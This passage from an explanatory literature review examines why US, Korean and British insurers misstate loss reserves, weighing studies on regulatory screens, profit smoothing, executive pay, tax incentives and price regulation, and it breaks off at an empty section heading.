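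The finding that weak insurers understate their reserves is more secure than the doubt about whether they do so to pass the regulators' screen. The number of breaches and the probability of insolvency tend to rise together, so a regression struggles to separate their effects and may show no clear effect of the fourth breach even if some managers do respond to it. The predicted probability of insolvency may also be too low for an insurer that has under-reserved, because researchers estimate it partly from accounts that the low reserve makes look healthier.

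### Under-reserving can also come first

Both explanations assume that weakness gives managers a motive to set low reserves, but a low reserve can also make an insurer weak. An insurer bases its prices partly on what it thinks past claims will cost. If it honestly underestimates that cost, it will charge too little for new policies and lose money on those too. Researchers would therefore find that weak insurers had under-reserved even if no manager had manipulated the reserves.

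PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004) reports evidence consistent with this from the rating agency A.M. Best, which examined 871 US property-casualty insurers that had run into serious financial trouble over 34 years. It identified the main cause for 562 of them. The most common was deficient reserves or inadequate pricing, at 37.2%.

A.M. Best groups two problems that often result from the same mistake into a single category, which doesn't show whether the reserves were deficient by accident. Some managers may have made an honest error and hidden it after discovering it. Anyone trying to establish a motive therefore needs to know whether the under-reserving began before or after the insurer became weak.

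### Evidence that could identify the motive

The two motives would produce different patterns among the weakest insurers. Suppose an insurer would report eight breaches with honest reserves, and no defensible reserve would bring that below four. It cannot escape the screen by under-reserving, but it still has reason to look stronger to customers. If managers respond to the screen, under-reserving should be concentrated among insurers that can get from four or five breaches to three. If they respond to weakness in general, under-reserving should increase steadily as insurers get weaker.

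The extra under-reserving that Petroni found near the limit fits the first pattern. However, a researcher who sorts insurers by how many tests they would have failed with honest reserves again relies on hindsight, so insurers whose claims turned out unexpectedly high will appear to have under-reserved to pass.

A better test would use breaches unrelated to claims. The 2024 manual treats an investment yield of 2.0% or less as unusual. When interest rates fall, some insurers breach that limit, and those that already had three breaches reach four. Their claims haven't become more expensive, so if they then under-reserve more than similar insurers with only one or two breaches, the screen is a plausible reason. Researchers could also study what happens when the NAIC changes a ratio's limits. An insurer whose ratio lies between the old and new limits gains or loses a breach without any change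 in its financial health.

US regulators made a larger rule change in 1994, when they adopted risk-based capital requirements, which tie an insurer's required surplus to its risks. Gaver and Paterson (1999), in *Managing Insurance Company Financial Statements to Meet Regulatory and Tax Reporting Goals*, expected managers to care less about their IRIS ratios afterwards, because regulators now had another measure of solvency. For 1990 to 1995, they examined three ways to improve the ratios: lower loss reserves, the timing of investment gains and losses, and transactions in the insurer's own stock. They modelled the three decisions together because a manager who uses one method may not need another.

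They describe the support for their prediction as qualified. The evidence that managers responded less to IRIS after the change was stronger for investment gains and stock transactions than for reserves. The investment and stock results are still some evidence that managers had been trying to influence their IRIS ratios, since a forecasting mistake cannot explain when an insurer chose to sell an investment.

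The result for reserves may be weaker because the new rule also rewarded low reserves. Under risk-based capital, an insurer whose surplus falls below 200% of a benchmark has to give its regulator a plan to restore it. If the benchmark for the invented insurer is 12, an honest surplus of 20 is 167% of it, and cutting the reserve by 5 raises the surplus to 25, or 208%. The cut also lowers the benchmark slightly, because the benchmark depends partly on the reserve. Managers who stopped worrying about IRIS could therefore have kept their reserves low for the new test. The study also covers only two year-ends after the change, a short period for detecting a shift in noisy reserve errors.

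### Korea and the United Kingdom

If the IRIS screen were the only reason insurers under-reserve, weak insurers in other countries would not tend to do so. *Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Kim and Lee, 2003) compared Korean insurers' reserves with the ratings the country's insurance supervisor gave them. Korea limited an insurer's premiums to 500% of its regulatory solvency margin, so weak insurers there also had a regulatory reason to make their capital look larger.

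Kim and Lee found that insurers with the two lower ratings had under-reserved by 10.4% on average, while those with the two higher ratings had over-reserved by 6.9%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if ratings were unrelated to errors. But the study covers only 11 insurers over three years, 1993 to 1995. Its 33 observations are not independent, because each insurer's successive reserves overlap.

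The study also measures each error after only two years, when insurers had settled about 70% of claims by value. Of the six measures of strength that Kim and Lee compared one at a time, only the supervisor's rating and investment returns showed a clear difference. The ratio of premiums to capital, the measure closest to the regulatory limit, showed no clear difference on its own but was significant in a regression with nine variables. That regression used only 33 observations, so its results could change considerably with a few more insurers.

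Kim and Lee go too far when they interpret the average under-reserve of 3.6% across all insurers as a sign that Korean companies wanted to look financially sound. Individual errors ranged from a 30% over-reserve to a 66% under-reserve, with a standard deviation of 20.7%. Even if the 33 observations were independent, the standard error of the average would be 3.6%, so an average this far from zero could easily be due to chance.

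Veprauskaite and Adams (2018), in *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves*, studied errors in British insurers' reserves from 1991 to 2005. They measured weakness by leverage, defined as claims liabilities as a share of assets. More leveraged insurers tended to under-reserve, as in the United States, but those whose claims liabilities reached about 90% of assets tended to over-reserve.

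Veprauskaite and Adams attribute the reversal to regulators, who can require a fragile insurer to raise capital or hold larger reserves. That would also explain why the weakest companies need not under-reserve the most, because regulators are already watching them and they have less freedom to choose a low figure. However, the powers that Veprauskaite and Adams cite come from a law passed in 2000, and about two-thirds of the reserves in their study predate it. Earlier regulators may have applied similar pressure, but the dates make the explanation less certain.

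Their measure of weakness, reported leverage, could also produce some of the reversal by itself. An insurer with assets of 100 and true claims liabilities of 85 has leverage of 85%. If it over-reserves by 5, it reports 90% and joins the most indebted group because it was cautious. Veprauskaite and Adams use a statistical method meant to handle feedback between variables, but such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The effect of reserving on leverage also makes their main finding more convincing, because under-reserving lowers reported leverage and so makes under-reservers less likely to appear among indebted insurers.

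### Insurers below their target rating

Customers can give an insurer a reason to under-reserve even when regulators don't. Many businesses refuse to buy from an insurer rated below A− by A.M. Best. Such an insurer loses business that a slightly better rating would bring, even if it can pay its claims and has few unusual IRIS ratios.

Eastman, Eckles and Halek (2017), in *Asymmetry in Earnings Management Surrounding Targeted Ratings*, tested whether US insurers bias their reserves to reach a target rating. Using data for 1992 to 2008, they estimated each insurer's target and compared it with its actual rating from A.M. Best. Insurers below their target understated their reserves, while insurers above it showed no sign of biasing them in either direction.

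Insurers do not publish their target ratings, so the result depends on how well the researchers guessed them. Eastman and colleagues tried several approaches, including a statistical model, the insurer's past ratings and a fixed target of A− for companies that mainly insure businesses, and got similar results each time. The fixed target is the most persuasive because it is based on customers' behaviour and does not depend on the insurer's own accounts.

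This is good evidence that insurers care how parties other than the regulator judge them, as Grace and Leverty's argument implies. The direction of cause is less clear, since A.M. Best's analysts may cut an insurer's rating because its reserves look too low. Under-reserving would then have caused the insurer to fall below its target rating, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it under-reserved to reach that target.

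### Storms as a test

A recent working paper uses weather shocks to avoid some of these problems. Managers can't control when a severe storm hits, and the losses can reduce an insurer's surplus and push it towards the risk-based capital threshold. Researchers can compare how reserve errors change at insurers in different financial positions. If an insurer's errors shift towards under-reserving after a storm pushes it close to the threshold, poor reserving in earlier years is an unlikely explanation.

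Insurers near the threshold and smaller insurers shifted towards under-reserving after such shocks. But insurers that outsiders already knew to be weak, such as those with low credit ratings, either over-reserved more or under-reserved less.

A threshold can explain that difference more easily than general weakness can, because the low-rated insurers should have had the strongest wish to look healthier. An insurer slightly above the threshold can avoid attention by trimming its reserve, whereas one with a poor rating already has the attention of its regulator and customers, and has more to lose if they find another problem. The British reversal at very high leverage also fits this explanation.

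The contrast with the target-rating study is smaller than it looks, because an insurer can fall below its own target and still have a respectable rating. An insurer rated B++ that wants an A− may gain a lot of business from a modest improvement, while one with a much lower rating may gain nothing from the same improvement.

Storms could make insurers under-reserve by accident. Damage claims are hard to estimate in the first weeks, and a shortage of builders can raise repair costs beyond what an honest insurer expected. But low-rated insurers face the same shortages, so rising repair costs cannot easily explain why their errors moved the other way.

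## Do insurers use reserves to smooth profits or raise managers' pay?

Managers of a healthy insurer, who have no weakness to hide, may still want steady profits, and their pay may depend on the profit they report. Either motive can lead them to reserve too much in one year and too little in another. These errors can cancel out when averaged over many years, so researchers have to check whether they rise and fall with profits or bonuses.

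### Moving profit from a good year to a bad one

Suppose an insurer that reserves exactly what it expects to pay would earn 50 in a good year and 10 in the bad year that follows. At the end of the good year it expects to pay another 100 on its claims, but it books a reserve of 120. The extra 20 counts as an expense and cuts that year's profit to 30. A year later the insurer lowers its estimate for the same claims by 20. This reduction, called favourable development, raises the bad year's profit to 30.

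| | Good year | Bad year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit with honest reserves | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Effect of the reserve | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Reported profit | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If the bad year comes first, the insurer can under-reserve by 20 and make up the shortfall from the good year's profit. This is riskier, because a second bad year would leave no profit to cover the shortfall.

*Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Investment Income of Property/Casualty Insurance Companies*, a doctoral dissertation by Zhang (2014), gives several reasons for managers to want steady profits. Investors may suspect hidden problems when profit falls short of what they expected, and steady earnings can make it cheaper to raise money. In a 2005 survey that Zhang cites, 78% of 400 executives said they would give up long-term value to smooth reported earnings. The survey wasn't specific to insurance, but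 few industries have an expense as large and as uncertain as a loss reserve.

### Early evidence

Anderson made one of the first tests for smoothing in 1971, using 36 stock companies, which are insurers owned by shareholders. He recalculated their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) with the reserve errors removed. The reported ratios for 1955 to 1964 varied less than the recalculated ones, as they would if managers had been smoothing. Smith repeated the test in 1980 for car liability insurers and found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance. He called his evidence unconvincing because he had not accounted for other influences on reserves.

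Weiss (1985) used a regression to account for inflation and interest rates. Both affected the reserve errors of car liability insurers, but so did the insurers' results. According to Eastman, Weiss found that insurers tended to under-reserve in bad years, when their combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premiums) was high.

Elizabeth Grace (1990) found that insurers with high average profits over the previous three years tended to under-reserve, and she concluded that managers were trying to keep profits at that level. Grace and Leverty later objected that an insurer with three years of high profits may well be having a fourth, and would then have no reason to under-reserve. Also, an insurer whose reserve shortfall has been growing for three years will have reported high profits in those years and will have a low reserve now, whatever its managers intended. Her result is therefore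 weaker evidence of smoothing than Weiss's.

### Why luck looks like smoothing

Adding the reserve error back to reported profit can make luck look like smoothing, as the earlier example of two honest insurers showed, because the same error ends up on both sides of the regression. In *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk*, Zhang describes this problem and argues that it leaves researchers with no good measure of profit.

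Some simple algebra shows how the problem arises. Let $P$ be the profit an insurer would report with an honest reserve, and $m$ the amount it deliberately adds to the reserve. Let $u$ be luck, meaning the amount by which claims end up costing less than an honest estimate. Ignoring tax, and assuming the reserve was right at the start of the year,

$$\text{Reported profit} = P - m$$

$$\text{Reserve error} = m + u$$

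$$\text{Corrected profit} = \text{reported profit} + \text{reserve error} = P + u$$

Luck appears in both the reserve error and the corrected profit. If no insurer manipulates its reserve, $m$ is zero, but a regression of the error on corrected profit still gives a positive slope. If luck is unrelated to $P$, the slope is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

If honest profit has a standard deviation of 20 and luck has one of 10, the slope is 100 divided by 500, or 0.2. A researcher would conclude that insurers add 20 to their reserves for every extra 100 of profit, when they actually add nothing.

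Anderson's comparison has the same weakness. Corrected profit includes luck that nobody could have foreseen, so it varies more than the profit an honest insurer reports. In this example, the standard deviation is 22.4 for corrected profit and 20 for reported profit, so the honest insurer appears to have smoothed its profits.

The problem can affect a whole industry at once. In Zhang's data, reserves were too high by an average of 3.3% of assets in 1996, too low by 2.0% in 2001 and too high again by 4.0% in 2007. Underwriting results worsened until 2001 and then improved. This may be a sign of smoothing, as Zhang suggests, but a forecasting mistake shared by insurers in the late 1990s would have produced the same pattern.

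Using reported profit instead creates a different problem, because it already includes the effect of any manipulation. An insurer that smooths perfectly reports the same profit every year, which leaves the researcher no variation to study. Honest mistakes also affect reported profit, since accidentally setting a reserve too low raises it.

### Insurers that just avoid a loss

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2003) found that insurers reporting a small profit had under-reserved relative to those reporting a small loss, which suggests that some managers lowered their reserves to avoid reporting a loss. Insurers with the highest earnings tended to add the most to their reserves. Publicly traded insurers and mutuals adjusted their reserves to avoid reporting losses, while privately held stock companies did not.

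Honest mistakes are less likely to distort a comparison of insurers just above and just below zero profit than a regression on all profits. An accidental underestimate can turn a small loss into a small profit, but it can also turn a larger loss into a small one. Without manipulation, insurers with small profits and those with small losses should therefore have similar reserve errors.

The difference between types of owner is also plausible. Shareholders of a public company rely on its published profit, while the owners of a private one may run it themselves. Mutuals can't sell shares, so they find it hard to raise capital, and Eastman suggests that regulators and rating agencies may therefore watch them more closely.

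Later studies disagree about whether insurers avoid reporting losses by under-reserving. Grace and Leverty found in 2010 that insurers with small profits under-reserved more than those with losses. In 2012 they controlled for more incentives and found no significant link between reserve errors and an insurer's place in the profit distribution. They suggested that insurers don't manage reserves to avoid a loss. Zhang thinks they may have missed the effect because they used reported profit. That can't be the full explanation, because Beaver and colleagues also grouped insurers by reported profit and did find an effect.

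Eastman's regressions on target ratings also bear on loss avoidance, because they control for profit group as well as each insurer's predicted probability of insolvency. They use 18,680 annual observations. Relative to what claims later cost, insurers with small profits had reserves about 0.8% of assets lower than a comparison group made up mainly of insurers with larger losses. Insurers with small losses also had reserves 0.6% lower, and the gap between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so the result is not clear support for loss avoidance. Among insurers that mostly cover businesses, the small-profit effect fell to about 0.2% and was no longer statistically significant.

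The evidence that insurers cut reserves specifically to avoid reporting a loss is mixed. Studies more consistently find that very profitable insurers over-reserve, and Eastman's regressions show this too. Either smoothing profits or reducing that year's tax could explain it.

### Tests that use investment income

Insurers also earn money by investing premiums, and a good year for investments gives managers the same reason to put profit aside as a good year for underwriting. Investment income is useful for testing whether they do this because it doesn't include the reserve error. Actuaries also have little reason to consider it when setting reserves, because accounting rules generally require insurers to reserve the full amount they expect to pay, without deducting the interest they will earn before paying. If reserves rise when investments do well, actuarial methods are therefore an unlikely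 cause.

In the dissertation, Zhang tested this on 11,210 annual observations from 1996 to 2007. Insurers over-reserved more, or under-reserved less, when their investment income was higher. The link was clear for claims from the latest accident year but not for older ones. This fits profit smoothing, since managers have the most room for judgment on new claims.

Zhang found a positive link even though two obvious alternative explanations would push the result the other way. Unexpected inflation makes claims cost more than the insurer expected, and it tends to come with higher interest rates, which raise investment income. High investment returns can also tempt insurers to accept riskier customers, and an insurer that overlooks the extra risk will under-reserve.

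A tax motive is harder to rule out. An insurer with high investment income has more taxable profit, and over-reserving postpones the tax. Zhang controlled for this, but both motives would lead an insurer to over-reserve in the same years. Managers also control part of the insurer's investment income, because they choose when to sell assets at a gain or a loss. This problem is less serious because the finding held for different measures of investment income.

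When Zhang separated insurers by ownership, the effect was significant at mutuals but not at stock companies. Mutuals held more of their investments in shares during these years and relied heavily on investment income, so they may have had more to smooth. This effect is the best evidence in these studies that insurers smooth profits, because luck with claims alone can't produce it, but the evidence applies mainly to mutuals.

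In the paper on firm risk, Zhang tested a related prediction. If managers use reserves to offset swings in investment income, insurers with larger swings should make larger reserve errors in both directions. Zhang found that they did, using about 14,000 observations, but the effect was tiny. Insurers whose investment returns were one standard deviation more volatile had errors larger by about 0.08% of assets, while the standard deviation of the errors was about 10% of assets.

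The size of an error is also weak evidence of motive, since an insurer that takes risks with its investments may take them in underwriting too. When Zhang tested the direction of the errors, neither the level nor the volatility of investment income had a significant effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the dissertation, because the paper measured the level as an average over the previous five years. Insurers that smooth profits respond to changes from one year to the next, and a five-year average removes most of those changes.

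### Insurers that have another way to smooth

Many insurers belong to groups under common ownership, and companies in a group can use reinsurance to move profit between them. Suppose one company expects a profit of 40 and another expects a loss of 10. The first can reinsure profitable policies with the second, so that the premiums and claims appear in the second company's accounts. Both then report a profit without changing their reserves. An insurer outside a group has no sister company to do this with.

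Berry-Stölzle, Carson and Song (2016) therefore expected single insurers to smooth profits through reserves more than group members do. According to Eastman, they found that this was so and concluded that the two methods are substitutes.

This is more informative than another finding that errors rise with profits, because it tests a prediction about where smoothing should be strongest. But luck can still distort the result. The false slope in the earlier formula gets steeper as luck accounts for more of the variation in profit. If single insurers have less predictable claims than group members, a study that adds the error back to profit would find more "smoothing" among single insurers even if none of them smoothed profits.

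### Bonuses with a floor and a ceiling

A bonus tied to profit doesn't always reward a low reserve. Suppose a manager receives nothing if profit is below 20, then 1% of any profit above 20, up to a maximum at a profit of 60. A manager who expects a profit of 40 can raise the bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 by cutting the reserve by 10. One who expects 70 can add 10 to the reserve, still receive the maximum bonus of 0.4, and release the 10 into next year's profit. A manager who expects 5 and can't plausibly reach 20 also loses nothing by over-reserving now, which makes next year's target easier to reach.

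Healy described this pattern in 1985, and researchers can use it to tell whether managers are pursuing bonuses or smoothing profits. In a very bad year, a manager who wants steady profits would under-reserve to raise reported profit, while one who has already lost the bonus would over-reserve. Gaver, Gaver and Austin found in 1995 that managers in other industries raised reported profit when they were below the bonus threshold, which fits smoothing better.

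Eckles and Halek (2010) were the first to link insurers' reserve errors to executives' pay. According to Eastman's summary, insurers whose executives received more of their pay as bonuses tended to under-reserve if their performance was adequate and over-reserve if it was poor or good, which is the pattern Healy's account predicts.

Honest mistakes could explain part of this pattern. Overestimating claims lowers reported profit, so an over-reserved insurer is more likely to land in the poor group. But such mistakes should also leave the good group under-reserved, and Eckles and Halek found that it was over-reserved. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the good group, although very profitable insurers also have a tax reason to over-reserve. The study would be more convincing if it compared each manager's expected profit with the floor and ceiling in that manager's contract, because "poor"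 and "good" performance only approximate those limits.

### Pay in shares

Shares and options reward managers for a high share price, and under-reserving can raise the price by raising reported profit. Browne, Ma and Wang (2009) found that insurers under-reserved more when their executives' pay was more sensitive to the share price. Lin and Lai found a similar pattern for managers with large holdings of shares and options that they could sell or exercise in the next period. The timing matters because, to gain from the higher price, a manager has to sell before the insurer corrects the estimate.

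Eckles and Halek also found under-reserving among managers who exercised options and among those who held more restricted stock, which can't be sold until certain conditions are met. They found no such link for new option awards. This fits the same explanation, since a manager who has just received options may prefer the share price to rise later.

Three studies thus link managers' pay to under-reserving, with more consistent evidence for shares than for bonuses. None shows that pay causes the under-reserving. Insurers that pay heavily in shares may also be growing faster or writing less predictable business, which would make them more likely to underestimate claims by accident.

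Browne and colleagues found that bonuses had no effect on reserves, which seems to contradict Eckles and Halek. But Browne and colleagues combined bonuses with long-term incentive pay and didn't separate managers by how close they were to a bonus. If some managers under-reserve to earn a bonus and others over-reserve, the average effect could be close to zero.

### Stock companies and mutuals

Most studies of pay cover only public companies, which have to publish it. Eastman used data from Nebraska, which required every insurer licensed there to report what it paid its top executives. His sample of 168 insurers and groups from 2003 to 2005 includes private companies and mutuals, and accounts for about half of US premiums. Bonuses made up 22% of executives' pay on average.

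He tested whether reserve errors varied with the bonus share, first in a separate regression for each type of company and then in one regression for all of them. The table shows the change in reserve error, as a percentage of assets, associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in the bonus share. A positive figure means more over-reserving, and an asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

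| Type of insurer | All executives, separate regressions | All executives, one regression | Chief executives, separate regressions | Chief executives, one regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private stock | +0.43* | +0.43* | −0.53* | +0.12 |
| Public stock | +0.41* | +0.09 | +0.27* | +0.01 |
| Mutual | +0.04 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.01 |

Eastman concludes from the separate regressions that managers of stock companies, but not of mutuals, manage reserves to increase their pay. The single regressions give this much less support. For all executives, the effect nearly disappears at public companies. It is larger at mutuals than at public companies, though still uncertain. For chief executives alone, there is no clear effect at any type of company.

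The direction of the effect is also a problem. Most of the significant estimates show over-reserving, which lowers this year's profit. That would help a manager who had already earned the maximum bonus or had no chance of one, but Eastman couldn't see the profit levels at which bonuses started or were capped. He counts an effect in either direction as evidence of manipulation, which makes his theory hard to prove wrong. Bigger bonuses go with higher reserves when he looks at all executives of private companies and with lower reserves when he looks only at their chief executives, and his theory can explain both results.

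He also follows earlier studies in controlling for whether each insurer turned out to have over-reserved or under-reserved, so part of the outcome is again on both sides of the regression. Because this control holds the direction of the error fixed, the bonus estimate mainly reflects how large the errors were. The claim that pay affects reserves only at stock companies is therefore tentative.

Eastman also looked at the few companies that listed an in-house actuary among their highest-paid staff. Among these, public companies tended to under-reserve more when bonuses made up a larger share of the actuary's pay. But the sample had only 70 observations across all types of company, too few to show that bonuses influence the people who make the estimates.

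If the difference between stock companies and mutuals is real, neither of Eastman's explanations fits it well. He suggests that mutuals may pay a smaller share of total compensation as bonuses, but in his data the share was 22% at mutuals and almost the same at stock companies. He also suggests that mutuals base bonuses on measures that reserves can't affect, such as customer retention. But industry surveys he cites from 2012 and 2013 found that about 80% of mutuals used incentive pay and that profit was the most common measure. Managers at mutuals therefore seem to have had a similar financial reason to manage reserves. If they smoothed investment income, as Zhang's dissertation indicates, but didn't respond to their bonuses, they probably smoothed for some reason other than pay.

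## When do insurers overstate their reserves?

Insurers with large tax bills have a reason to set their reserves too high, because loss reserves are the largest deduction on a typical property-casualty insurer's tax return, according to *The effect of SSAP 101 on loss provisioning by property-casualty insurers* (Cheng, Chow and colleagues, 2018).

### What an extra 10 of reserve saves

Suppose an insurer expects to pay 100 on its claims but reserves 110. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the extra 10 cuts this year's tax by 2.1. If the insurer releases the 10 three years later, its taxable profit rises by 10 and it pays the 2.1 then. In effect, the government has lent it 2.1 without interest. At 4% a year, the loan is worth about 0.26. The insurer can prolong the loan by adding a new 10 whenever it releases an old one.

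The actual saving is slightly smaller. Since 1986, as Altman-Leach and Vannoy (2025), in *Why Do Insurance Companies Discount Unpaid Loss Reserves?*, explain, insurers have had to discount their reserves for tax purposes, using factors from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. If an insurer expects to pay $L$ in $N$ years and the interest rate is $r$, its first deduction is

$$\frac{L}{(1+r)^N}$$

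If an insurer expects to pay 10 in three years, it first deducts the discounted value, which is 8.89 at 4%. At a 21% tax rate, it therefore defers 1.87 of tax at first instead of 2.1. It deducts the remaining 1.11 over the next three years.

Part of the saving becomes permanent if the tax rate falls before the insurer releases the reserve. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the main US corporate rate from 46% to 34%. An insurer that deducted an extra 10 at the old rate and released it at the new one saved 4.6 and later paid 3.4. In *The Influence of Income Tax Rules on Insurance Reserves*, Bradford and Logue (1999) calculate that the change gave insurers unusually large incentives to overstate their reserves from 1985 to 1987. Cheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that insurers did so. Bradford and Logue are more cautious, because insurers revise their reserves for many reasons and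 taxes are not the only incentive that varies over time.

The IRS allows insurers to deduct only a "fair and reasonable" estimate of their unpaid losses, but it has struggled to show that a particular reserve is too high. In *Utah Med. Ins. Ass'n v. Commissioner*, Judge Colvin let an insurer deduct the full $45.7 million it claimed for 1991. In a later case that PwC describes, the IRS argued that the insurer Acuity had overstated its $660 million reserve for 2006 by $96 million, or about 15%, but the court ruled for Acuity.

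Over-reserving also lowers reported profit and surplus, so it suits insurers that can spare both. Penalva found in 1998 that financially healthy insurers tended to overstate their reserves, and Grace and Leverty's 2012 study found that insurers raise reserves for tax purposes. However, healthy insurers with high profits may also over-reserve to save some of that profit for a worse year. To separate the two motives, researchers need something that changes the tax benefit without affecting insurers' wish for steady profits.

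### A rule that made doubtful deductions riskier

In January 2012, an accounting standard called SSAP 101 made insurers more likely to have to record a liability for tax they could owe if the tax authority rejected a deduction. The previous standard required a liability only if that loss was "probable". SSAP 101 lowered the test to "more likely than not" and required insurers to assume that the tax authority would examine the deduction with full knowledge of the facts. If the expected loss exceeds half the tax saved, the insurer must record a liability for the full tax saving.

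Suppose an insurer overstated its reserve by 10, which saved it 3.5 in tax at the 35% rate of the time, and it expected to lose 2 of that saving if inspectors examined the deduction. SSAP 101 required it to record a liability for the full 3.5, however unlikely an inspection was. The extra documentation could also help inspectors find the overstatement.

Cheng and colleagues studied US insurers' reserves for the latest accident year, where managers have the most discretion, using 6,610 annual observations from 2009 to 2014. These reserves averaged about 10% of assets. After the rule took effect, they fell by about 0.5% of assets, allowing for other influences.

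The fall is weak evidence on its own, because insurers may have expected cheaper claims after 2011. Comparing public and private insurers is more informative. Publicly traded insurers had followed a similar rule in their shareholder accounts since 2007, so SSAP 101 should have changed less for them than for private insurers (here including mutuals). In conference slides titled *The Effect of Corporate Taxation on Loss Provisioning of Property-Casualty Insurers*, Cheng and colleagues report no clear difference in trend between the two groups before 2012. By 2014, reserves had fallen more at private insurers than at public ones, and the difference was 0.4 to 0.7% of assets, depending on the method.

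This is stronger evidence of a tax motive than a correlation between profits and over-reserving. Smoothing or luck with claims can produce such a correlation, but neither explains why private insurers in particular changed course in 2012. Insurers didn't choose the date of the rule, and the rule had no effect on what their claims would cost. A researcher still has to assume that nothing else affected private insurers differently at the same time, such as a court ruling on a type of insurance they sell more of.

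Lower reserves could also mean that private insurers had cheaper claims. The published version of the study, *The effect of accounting for income tax uncertainty on tax-deductible loss accruals* (2022), therefore uses reserve errors instead. Private insurers' errors fell by 0.8 to 1.1% of assets relative to those of public insurers. This implies each private insurer gave up a tax benefit of $1.79 million to $4.4 million a year.

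The results for smaller groups are less certain. Insurers that made a loss cut their reserves less, as expected, since they had less tax to save. Insurers with a higher chance of a tax audit cut theirs more, but the effect was small. The working paper reports the difference between insurers at the 75th and 25th percentiles of audit risk as 0.92% of assets, but its own calculation gives 0.92% of the average reserve, which is about 0.1% of assets.

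It isn't obvious that audit risk should matter in that direction either. The rule requires every insurer to assume it will be audited, so the biggest change could have come from insurers that had seldom been audited. The finding on actuaries reversed between the working paper, where private insurers with in-house actuaries made larger cuts, and the published version, where insurers with external actuaries responded more.

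### How the spread of errors points to a motive

Researchers can also look at which reserves an insurer misstates. Goh, Kamiya and Lou point out in *How do insurance companies manage reserves?* (2025) that the reward for misstating a reserve depends on the line of business and, when the reward is a tax benefit, also on the accident year.

If the tax discount factor is 0.97 in a line of insurance where insurers pay claims quickly and 0.85 in a slower one (both figures are invented), an extra 10 of reserve cuts this year's taxable income by 9.7 in the fast line and 8.5 in the slow one. The factor also varies by accident year, because insurers have had more time to settle older claims. An insurer that wants to save tax this year therefore has reason to add reserves in some lines and accident years rather than others.

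Risk-based capital rules, which tie required surplus to risk, create a different pattern because cutting reserves lowers required capital more in riskier lines. Regulators multiply each line's reserve by a factor based on the industry's worst results in that line. If the factor is 40% in one line and 10% in another, cutting the reserve by 10 lowers required capital by 4 in the riskier line and by 1 in the safer one, before the formula combines these charges with those for other risks. Within a line, the factor is the same for every accident year.

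A manager who only wants steady profits cares about the total reserve, since a dollar reserved in one line of insurance has the same effect on profit as a dollar reserved in another.

| Motive | Does the reward vary by line? | Does it vary by accident year? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving tax | Yes | Yes |
| Meeting capital requirements | Yes | No |
| Smoothing profits | No | No |

Goh and colleagues studied 45,197 observations from 2000 to 2012, each covering one line of business at one company in one year, and found that both tax and capital incentives affected the size and distribution of insurers' errors. *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, KeAi, therefore suggests that regulators monitor the distribution of reserves rather than the total.

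The way an insurer distributes its over-reserving can suggest a tax motive that the total can't reveal. Suppose two insurers each over-reserve by 10 in a good year. If one spreads the 10 evenly and the other puts it where the tax saving is largest, only the second looks as if it is avoiding tax. Luck is also a less likely explanation, because there is no reason why claims that turn out cheaper than expected would follow the tax authority's discount factors more closely at insurers with more tax to save.

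But smoothing may leave a pattern too. Managers who want to hide an adjustment would probably choose lines with uncertain claims and recent accident years, where actuaries can defend a wide range of estimates. Zhang's evidence of smoothing was clear only for the latest accident year. Slow-paying lines are often the most uncertain and also have the largest tax discounts, so the two patterns can overlap. Comparing insurers with high and low taxable profits in the same line doesn't fully separate the two motives, because high profits strengthen both. A change in the interest rate the IRS uses would be a better test, since it alters the tax reward for every insurer regardless of profits.

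### Do price regulators push reserves up or down?

Where US insurers need a regulator's approval for their prices, their reserves can affect the prices they can charge. Researchers disagree about whether this leads insurers to overstate or understate their reserves.

Nelson argued in 2000 that insurers under-reserve to persuade regulators that they can afford to charge less, and found evidence for this. Her related research on 755 insurers from 1989 to 1993 suggested, according to Stanford News, that insurers were already discounting their reserves for the interest they would earn before paying claims, although accounting standards generally did not allow this. If an insurer expects to pay 100 but records 85 because interest will supply the other 15, its reserve looks 15 too low, but a low price looks easier to justify.

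*Political Cost Incentives for Managing the Property-Liability Insurer Loss Reserve* (Grace and Leverty, 2010) predicted that insurers would have reason to overstate their expected claims when regulators hold prices below the cost of providing insurance, because this helps them argue for an increase. The paper found that insurers with more of their business under strict price regulation had higher reserves relative to later estimates. Most of the effect came from insurers that under-reserved by less, for example by setting a reserve 3% too low instead of 5%. Strict regulation could therefore make some reserves more accurate by raising them.

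Nelson's tests and Grace and Leverty's differ mainly in what they control for. Eastman reports that Grace and Leverty considered Nelson's tests incomplete because the tests left out other incentives and ordinary causes of error. For example, if regulated insurers were also financially weaker, Nelson could have mistaken the effect of weakness for the effect of regulation. Grace and Leverty's 2012 study controlled for each insurer's predicted probability of insolvency and found the same result as Nelson.

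Cheng and colleagues also found that insurers with more regulated business had higher reserves. This is only modest support, because they used Grace and Leverty's measure of regulation and, in this regression, examined the size of the reserve without comparing it with later estimates.

The most persuasive test so far supports Nelson. In *Insurance Rate Regulation, Management of the Loss Reserve and Pricing*, Narayanamoorthy, Page and Song (2023) compared states with different price regulation and also studied changes in states that deregulated at different times. They found that insurers understate reserves where regulation is stricter. The different timing makes it harder to attribute this result to a lasting difference between regulated and unregulated insurers, though states may choose to deregulate when their insurance markets are already changing.

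Narayanamoorthy and colleagues also explain why an insurer would want permission to charge less. Regulators in some states let insurers set prices collectively, which can keep premiums above the competitive level. An insurer that wants to win customers by charging less than the others must convince the regulator that its claims will be cheap, and a low reserve helps it do that.

Nelson's result therefore has better support, but the dispute isn't settled. Both results could be right in different markets, since insurers gain from a low reserve where the official price is too high and from a high reserve where it is too low. A study that separated the two kinds of market could test this.

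### Why an average near zero can hide bias

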